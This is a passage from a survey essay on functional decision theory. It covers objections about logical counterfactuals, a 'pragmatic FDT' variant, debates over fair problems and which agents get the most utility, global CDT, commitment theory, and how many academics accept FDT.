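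Wolfgang Schwarz had made the objection more precise in his referee report, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Mathematicians often suppose something false to refute it, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, anything follows from them. For example, if the agent two-boxed, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

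Schwarz added that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent, because she would presumably remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that they rule out. He also asked how much else she should change when she supposes that FDT gives a different answer in one problem. If she doesn't hold its answers to other problems fixed, she might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

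The difficulty is worse when the predictor uses an approximate model of the agent. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that the model and the agent then compute different functions. The agent has to ask what one function would output if the other gave an answer that it can't give. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact about this. FDT would then give no recommendation even in the standard Newcomb problem, unless the simulation is exact. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full version of FDT needs theories of both "algorithmic similarity" and logical counterfactuals.

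One way out is to suppose something that could be true. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes in this problem. Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar idea, in which the agent asks how much money she would expect if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes. But if the predictor looks for a gene that makes people two-box, learning that her algorithm one-boxes would be evidence that she lacks the gene. She would then one-box, which FDT's supporters don't want. Counting only the effects on other algorithms wouldn't solve this, because someone could write a program that checks for the gene.

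### Does CDT need logical counterfactuals too?

Demski conceded that defining logical counterfactuals is "a grave difficulty" and said it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he didn't think any could. He argued that physics is mathematics, so a claim about what would happen if the agent acted differently is ultimately a claim about different mathematics. He added that EDT runs into the difficulty when an agent can prove what she will do.

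He did have a partial answer to Schwarz's point about probabilities. Logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, doesn't require certainty about everything that follows from known facts. But it had yielded only something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities, not the counterfactuals FDT needs. He also pointed to a toy theory, modal UDT, which defines the agent's possible worlds by what she can prove.

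Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that CDT involves impossible suppositions, because a CDT agent imagines her physical act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz disputed this. He said that when we ask what would happen if an agent one-boxed, we imagine her decision function outputting "one-box" too. He thought that the standard versions of CDT never appeal to impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options, and that even Pearl's version probably doesn't.

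A commenter on Demski's reply argued that we can describe a physical system mathematically and ask how it would develop if its state suddenly changed. The change would break physical law, but the question has a definite answer. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument that physics is mathematics, saying it would take more to show that CDT has the same problem.

Schwarz has the stronger argument in this exchange. A CDT agent can imagine a different physical event and follow its effects, without asking what another function would output if hers had returned a mathematically impossible result. An agent who knows her own source code might still be able to prove that she won't take a certain option, and it is unclear how she should then imagine taking it. But CDT faces this problem only in special cases, whereas FDT needs logical counterfactuals every time it compares two options.

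### Pragmatic FDT

In 2026 the defender of FDT who raised the problem of the note in Bomb proposed "pragmatic FDT", which tries to do without a theory of logical counterfactuals. The agent decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and its expected utility. This is her default.
2. She looks for likely isomorphisms between her decision process and other parts of the world. She uses the ordinary methods people use to judge whether two programs do the same thing, such as reading the code or testing many inputs.
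3. For each candidate, she finds the choice that would be best if the matching process followed hers. She weights this by the probability that the isomorphism is real, and otherwise assumes that the world ignores her choice, as in CDT.
4. If the best result beats the default, the isomorphism is "exploitable" and she acts on it. If none does, she follows CDT.

Suppose she is 90% sure that a predictor is running a faithful simulation of her, and she expects box B to be empty if she follows CDT. Her default is then worth $1,000, while one-boxing is worth $900,000 because there is a 90% chance that the simulation one-boxes too. She would take one box at this or any other probability above 0.1%, the threshold from the earlier calculation, so her choice changes at the point where the two options are equally good.

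The calculators pass the test for an isomorphism, since reversing the sign turns one machine's answers into the other's. The match is exploitable if the agent can gain by using it. Some abstract mapping may also connect the agent's brain to the US economy, though nobody has suggested a plausible one. Under the proposal, she has no reason to act on such a mapping unless she can understand it and predict how her choice would affect her through it.

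If the predictor looks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, the only candidate match would be between the agent's decision and her gene. To confirm that match, she would need evidence that the gene changes with her decision. She has none, so she falls back on causal decision theory and takes both boxes.

The proposal allows the advice to switch several times as predictors improve. The agent two-boxes against a predictor who goes by nationality, and usually against a shrewd human judge, but one-boxes against a predictor that simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she one-boxes there and two-boxes in reality.

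The proposal's admitted weakness is that the agent may fail to find an isomorphism that exists, in which case she two-boxes against an accurate predictor and probably leaves with $1,000. The proposal doesn't treat this as a defect, because an agent who assumed she could always find an isomorphism might face a case where one exists only if she can't find it. So two agents with different abilities can both be right to choose differently in the same problem.

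### Two methods that always agree

Bentham's Bulldog describes a case that any version of FDT has to address. The first box contains $3,000 if a predictor expects the agent to one-box, and nothing otherwise. The second contains $1,000. One predictor checks for a gene that is 99.9% correlated with two-boxing. Another runs a simulation that is 99.9% accurate. The two predictors make exactly the same mistakes, so their predictions always match, but an FDT agent two-boxes against the predictor that checks the gene and one-boxes against the one that runs the simulation.

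Bentham's Bulldog thinks this violates an obvious principle, "Equivalent predictions": if two methods always give the same predictions, it shouldn't matter which one the predictor used. Suppose both predictors send a signal, and the first signal to arrive determines how much money goes in the box. Since the signals always agree, it seems absurd to care which came first.

The principle is less obvious than it looks, because "always" could mean two things. It could mean that the methods agree in every actual case. They might still have disagreed if the agent had decided differently, because a change in her reasoning would have changed the simulation but not her gene. Or it could mean that the methods would agree whatever she decided. The gene would then depend on her decision as the simulation does, and an FDT agent should one-box whichever method is used.

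CDT draws a similar distinction. A CDT agent treats a machine that fills a box after seeing her choice differently from a gene that happens to match her choice every time, because only the machine responds to what she does. Perfect correlation alone can't settle the matter for anyone who accepts CDT, which Bentham's Bulldog thinks is probably the correct theory. But an FDT agent who gives this answer relies on a claim about what the simulation would have output, and the meaning of such claims is in dispute.

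Pragmatic FDT offers a practical way to draw the distinction. Before anyone makes a prediction, we could persuade some agents to reason differently and see whether the predictions about them change. They would change if the predictor simulates the agents, but not if it checks their genes. This test can't help if the two methods agree even after we interfere, but then we would also have lost the reason for thinking that the gene was independent of the agent's reasoning.

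### Taylor's objection

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (2026) that the logical counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist. Her title refers to the fable in which mice agree to hang a bell on the cat but can't find anyone to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty of working out what depends on what in equation 4 "technical rather than philosophical". Taylor replies that the problem is philosophical and isn't even well posed.

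She starts with a mathematical theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, that can describe computer programs and prove the output of any program that finishes. An example of a "computational logical counterfactual" is supposing that a program gives a different output from its real one.

Suppose an agent's program outputs "one-box". The theory proves this, so adding the claim that it outputs "two-box" produces a contradiction. In ordinary logic every statement then follows, including both "box B is full" and "box B is empty". To get a useful answer, we would have to give up some of the theory's theorems and keep others, and the theory doesn't determine which. Taylor concludes that FDT is ill-defined and that nobody can adequately formalise it. She applies this conclusion only to equation 4, not to UDT or other related theories.

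In an earlier post, *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), she described a robot that learns its own source code. It believes that it can do X or Y, does X, and later confirms by simulation that its code outputs X. It then can't coherently imagine what would have happened if the same code had output Y. One of her alternatives is to suppose that if the robot had done Y, its code would have been different. Like Schwarz's suggestion, this avoids impossible suppositions, and a predictor who had read the different code would have made a different prediction. But the robot still needs to know what else would have been different. If a gene shaped its owner's code, the gene might have been different too, and Bentham's Bulldog's problem arises again.

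Pragmatic FDT avoids Taylor's conclusion by giving up equation 4. It has no graph of logical dependence, and the agent never asks what would follow if mathematics were different. In the third step, she still assumes that a matching process would follow her choice. That assumption is harmless while she doesn't know what either process will output, but an agent who could already prove her own choice would face Taylor's contradiction again.

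Pragmatic FDT is therefore better thought of as a replacement for FDT than as a way to save it. It keeps the advice that made FDT attractive, to one-box against a simulator and to smoke in the lesion case, and it gives the agent a usable way to ignore the economy. But it starts from CDT, and its advice depends on which isomorphisms a particular agent can find. MacAskill said there was no fact about which processes run the same algorithm, and pragmatic FDT doesn't supply one. He allowed that "very major work" might produce a version of FDT that overcomes some of these problems, and pragmatic FDT is a plausible start. He would still reject it, because an agent who recognises herself in the predictor's simulation can follow all four steps and take the box with the bomb.

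## Does FDT get the most utility, and in which problems?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that its agents get more utility. They say that an FDT agent does better than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, better than an EDT agent in the smoking lesion problem, and better than either in Parfit's hitchhiker. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with a similar argument, "Why ain'cha rich?" *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that the taunt applies to EDT as well as CDT in the transparent Newcomb problem, where agents following either theory usually leave with $1,000.

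### What "most utility" could mean

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill found that Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper uses several different versions of the claim that FDT gets the most utility. Sometimes they compare how well followers of each theory do over their lives, and say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. Sometimes they mean the average result if an agent faced the same problem repeatedly. Elsewhere they mean expected utility, without saying when the agent calculates it, or they limit the claim to "fair" problems.

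The average payoff depends on where each repetition starts. If we repeat the transparent Newcomb problem from before the prediction, one-boxers average $990,010 and two-boxers $11,000. If we repeat it from the moment the agent sees a full box, two-boxers get $1,001,000 every time and one-boxers $1,000,000. Expected utility likewise depends on whether we calculate it from before the prediction or from when the agent sees the full box.

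MacAskill thought the lifetime claim was the most common, and replied that the best theory to follow depends on what the world is like. If his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. In a world where followers of FDT are burned at the stake, he would hope that she followed any other theory. A commenter objected that following EDT wouldn't change her genes. The objection is correct if he is deciding what to teach her. If we assigned theories to newborns at random, those given EDT would get cancer as often as the rest and would also miss the pleasure of smoking. But Yudkowsky and Soares invited MacAskill's answer when they asked what would be good news about a daughter, because followers of EDT judge acts by whether they are good news.

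### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no theory can win everywhere, because someone can always reward the followers of a rival theory. They claim only that FDT seems to do best in fair problems. Informally, these are problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor cares only whether the agent one-boxes, not why.

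By this definition, a world that burns followers of FDT is unfair, since they burn whatever they choose. A $1 million bonus for anyone whom a predictor expects to two-box in some other Newcomb's problem is also unfair. Bentham's Bulldog used a case like the bonus to argue that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because it also pays people according to how they would choose in a decision problem. But Newcomb's predictor responds to the choice the agent is actually facing, so the definition distinguishes the two cases.

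The answer also depends on whether we count the bonus and the later Newcomb's problem as one problem or two. Suppose we count them as one, tell the agent about both, and let both predictors model her with 99% accuracy. One-boxing is then worth $10,000 from the bonus and $990,000 from the boxes, or $1,000,000 in all. Two-boxing is worth $990,000 from the bonus and $11,000 from the boxes, or $1,001,000. An FDT agent therefore two-boxes and does as well as a CDT agent. She misses the bonus only if she has false beliefs about what depends on her choice, and then the problem isn't fair.

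Yudkowsky and Soares could not formalize the definition. They illustrate the difficulty with a game in which players are punished for acting the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. An FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. The game looks rigged, although the payoff depends only on what the player does. They would rather compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent playing against a copy of a CDT agent, but they know of no general way to find the matching game.

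MacAskill said that winning in a class of problems that nobody can define or show to be important is a weak argument for a theory. He also said that the claim that FDT gets more utility begs the question, because it assumes FDT's way of calculating expected utility. A CDT agent calculates that two-boxing has the higher expected utility, by exactly $1,000.

MacAskill is right about expected utility, but everyone agrees that one-boxers usually leave with more money. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that nearly everyone who one-boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem ends up with a million dollars. He still calls their choice irrational, and denies that a choice is rational just because people who make it tend to get rich.

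### Demski's decision trees

Demski agreed that the paper had "dropped the ball" on fairness, and answered with the one-player games he had applied to Bomb, where the claim is exact. Such a game is a decision tree in which chance picks the branch at some points, with stated probabilities, and the player picks it at others. Every path ends in a payoff. If the player can't tell two points apart, her policy must give the same move at both. UDT selects the policy with the highest expected payoff from the start of the tree.

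The tree can include a predictor's model as an extra point at which the player moves. In the transparent Newcomb problem, she first moves inside the model, where she sees a full box. That move, with a 1% chance of error, determines whether the real box is full. If it is, she has the same information as in the model and must make the same move. The tree gives the same expected values as before.

Payoffs in a tree depend only on moves and chance, so no tree can include a penalty for following FDT. The game against a copy of an FDT agent is also excluded, because a tree can include an opponent who always makes a certain move, or a copy of whoever is playing, but can't specify a copy of an FDT agent in particular.

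Demski thus gives MacAskill a well-defined class of problems, though a narrower one than Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind. The circularity remains, because UDT is optimal in these trees by definition. That won't persuade anyone who thinks the player should choose based on her prospects at the point she has reached. Whoever draws the tree must also decide beforehand what depends on the player's choice. The trees treat a simulation of her as one of her moves and her nationality as a chance event.

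MacAskill also meant his sandwich example to show that FDT does badly even when judged by the prior, since he thought an FDT agent would stick with avocado after discovering that she prefers hummus. Demski replied that the prior ranks policies, and this answer works for equation 4 too. The equation compares "avocado" and "hummus" only as responses to learning that she prefers hummus, so she chooses hummus.

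Demski acknowledged that his trees don't cover multiplayer games or logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts the agent hasn't worked out. Leaving out logical uncertainty is a serious gap because the 2017 paper concentrated on cases that involve it.

In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski defines a decision problem more broadly, as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a utility and a record of what happened. The function can use what the procedure would do in any number of situations, but not the procedure's code. He also wants problems to be "calibrated", meaning that the agent's probabilities match what happens when that agent faces the problem. The smoking lesion isn't calibrated for a CDT agent who knows that she and everyone like her will smoke, because the statistics linking smoking to the lesion can't apply to her.

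Demski concludes that, on the version of calibration he prefers, UDT gives an optimal procedure for each calibrated problem. But the procedure needs a prior, which the problem doesn't supply, so no single UDT procedure is optimal for all of them. An EDT agent needs only her present beliefs and preferences, and a CDT agent needs causal information as well. Demski calls the need for a prior "a real cost of UDT".

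### The numbered volunteers

A case with several players poses a harder problem for the prior. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, loops (2026) imagines 1,000 agents who run the same deterministic decision process and can't communicate. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million, while volunteers get nothing back. Each agent cares only about her own payoff.

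If the agents all have the same information, they all do the same thing. They lose $1 each if they volunteer and nothing if they don't, so nobody volunteers. If each agent instead has a serial number from 1 to 1,000 and knows what it is, CDT and EDT agents still don't volunteer, since volunteering can only cost an agent money. loops thinks FDT agents who choose single acts wouldn't volunteer either.

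FDT agents who choose policies do much better. Under one such policy, number 1 volunteers and the rest do nothing. An agent who doesn't yet know her number can expect (999 × $1,000,000 − $1)/1,000, or about $999,000, from this policy. If the agents could randomise instead, they would do best by each volunteering with a probability of about 0.7%, and would get about $992,000 on average.

FDT doesn't single out number 1, because a policy that selects any other single volunteer is equally good. The agents coordinate only because they break the tie in the same way. If number 1's program selects number 2 as the volunteer, number 2's selects number 1, and no one else volunteers, they all get nothing.

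In Bomb, defenders of FDT can say that an agent who takes Left will almost never see a bomb, but in this problem one agent is certain to lose, and she knows who she is. She loses only $1, but we can raise that amount, and judged by the prior, the policy still beats having no volunteer as long as volunteering costs less than $999 million.

An agent who didn't know her number might agree to this policy. But if she has always known that she is number 1, she never had a chance of being one of the winners, and it is hard to see why she should average over their payoffs. As loops notes, an agent who knows her number wouldn't want to become an FDT agent if the tie-break would go against her.

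Demski could say that these are 1,000 agents with separate interests, so a standard meant for one agent doesn't apply. In *Coherent Care*, he treats decisions as belonging to one agent only if they share a purpose. One test he considers is whether another procedure would be better from the standpoint of at least one decision and worse from none. Making number 1 volunteer fails that test, because she loses a dollar. This reply protects the prior standard only by limiting it to agents who already care how things go for one another.

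### Acts, characters and procedures

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are assessing different things. A theory's "evaluative focal point", in his terms, is the kind of thing it assesses, which might be acts, characters, rules or decision procedures. He also distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate is the criterion for winning, but a player uses rules of thumb to choose her moves, such as not bringing her queen out too early.

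MacAskill read Yudkowsky and Soares as looking mainly for the best decision procedure and then calling an act right if that procedure recommends it. CDT and EDT assess acts directly, so he found it odd to present FDT as their rival. He also doubted that any of the three is the best procedure. He uses rough heuristics himself, because working out the expected utility of every possible act would take years. He thought the answer to "what should we code into an AI?" would be far messier than any of these theories and would depend heavily on the AI's circumstances and computing power.

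Demski replied that we can narrow the assessment to an algorithm's output for a given input. We then ask only which response to that one situation is best, and the limits of the agent's computing power matter less.

MacAskill's own proposal is global CDT, which applies CDT to every focal point. It evaluates acts and characters separately, and in each case the right one is the one with the best expected effects. He illustrates it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Defecting is the right act, but it may be right to be a person who cooperates, for example if other people can tell what she is like. A stranded hitchhiker should also be someone who pays the driver, even though paying is the wrong act once she reaches the city. MacAskill sees no contradiction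 in this, because the act and the character are different things.

### Would each agent keep her own theory?

Demski thought that FDT kept its main advantage despite these distinctions. Suppose a CDT agent can choose today which theory she will follow in tomorrow's Newcomb's problem, and the predictor hasn't examined her yet. She would switch to FDT for the same reason she would commit in advance to one-boxing. An FDT agent in her position would keep FDT. Demski said that CDT and EDT agents would choose FDT in many of the paper's problems. He took this as a reason to want a single standard, on which the best procedures follow the best policies and the best policies recommend the best acts.

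The argument shows that a CDT agent would often give up CDT, but not that she would replace it with FDT. If the predictor examined her before she switched, becoming a one-boxer can't fill the box and will cost her $1,000. She would therefore prefer a theory on which she one-boxes only if the predictor examines her after the switch. Yudkowsky made this point in 2026, calling the replacement "Son-of-CDT" and insisting that it is not FDT.

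MacAskill can also accept that a CDT agent should switch. On his view, switching is the right act, even though her new procedure will sometimes recommend wrong ones. He says much the same about utilitarians, who may do more good if they don't reason like utilitarians. The drawback is that someone who chooses her character correctly may then have to do an act she knows is wrong.

Demski thinks this drawback is too serious. He argues in *Coherent Care* that a common purpose makes a collection of decisions one agent, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. The hitchhiker's preferences are the same in the city as they were in the desert. A supporter of CDT could answer that her purposes have changed, since she no longer needs the driver, but only her information has changed, and the dispute is about whether she should act on it.

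### Commitment theory

A July 2026 proposal, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to end the dispute by giving FDT's supporters a different subject. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study which choices an agent would have wanted to bind herself to in advance. The agent makes one "great commitment" to act on the answers. In Bomb*, she still takes Left out of loyalty to her past self, but she needn't claim that burning is the rational choice.

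The post makes two objections to global CDT. The first is that global CDT assesses many separate things, such as characters and rules, and loses the simple idea of acting as one would have committed to act. The second is that it fails in a version of counterfactual mugging where the result of the coin toss was fixed all along. Once the agent learns that she has lost, she gives no weight to winning, so even a disposition to pay looks like just a loss of $100. This objection applies if she assesses her dispositions only after hearing the result. MacAskill doesn't say when she should assess them, and an earlier assessment could favour paying.

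Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". He wanted to look for an account that tells people to always do what is rational before settling for one that tells them to make their future selves irrational. The post's author replied that rationality might have two facets, and admitted thinking the new framing ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions behind FDT.

The separation is still useful for analysis. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes FDT as combining updatelessness with a different notion of causality. Commitment theory covers only updatelessness, which means assessing a decision rule without conditioning on the current observation. An agent who makes the great commitment still has to work out which predictions depend on her choice.

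### How many academics accept FDT?

Bentham's Bulldog wrote in June 2026 that FDT had only one academic supporter, meaning Ben Levinstein, who had presented FDT in his paper with Soares. Bentham's Bulldog later corrected the post, saying that Levinstein doesn't accept the theory and that the number was probably zero. An earlier hint of this appeared in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023), which mentions FDT among the theories that agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem and refers to "their flaws, whatever they may be".

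In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the proponent of pragmatic FDT claimed to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist and asked to be counted. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post objected to counting only people who publish in philosophy journals, saying that many accomplished philosophers now work partly in industry, including at AI companies, and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. Neither the commenter nor Bentham's Bulldog cited a survey.

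Some academics are also hard to classify. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented in 2026 that CDT and FDT are both right, CDT about which act is rational and FDT about which decision algorithm is. He said he had been hinting at this in his academic work, and cited Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear (2026), *Tickles, iteration, and habits*. His position is close to MacAskill's, but he describes it as agreement with FDT.
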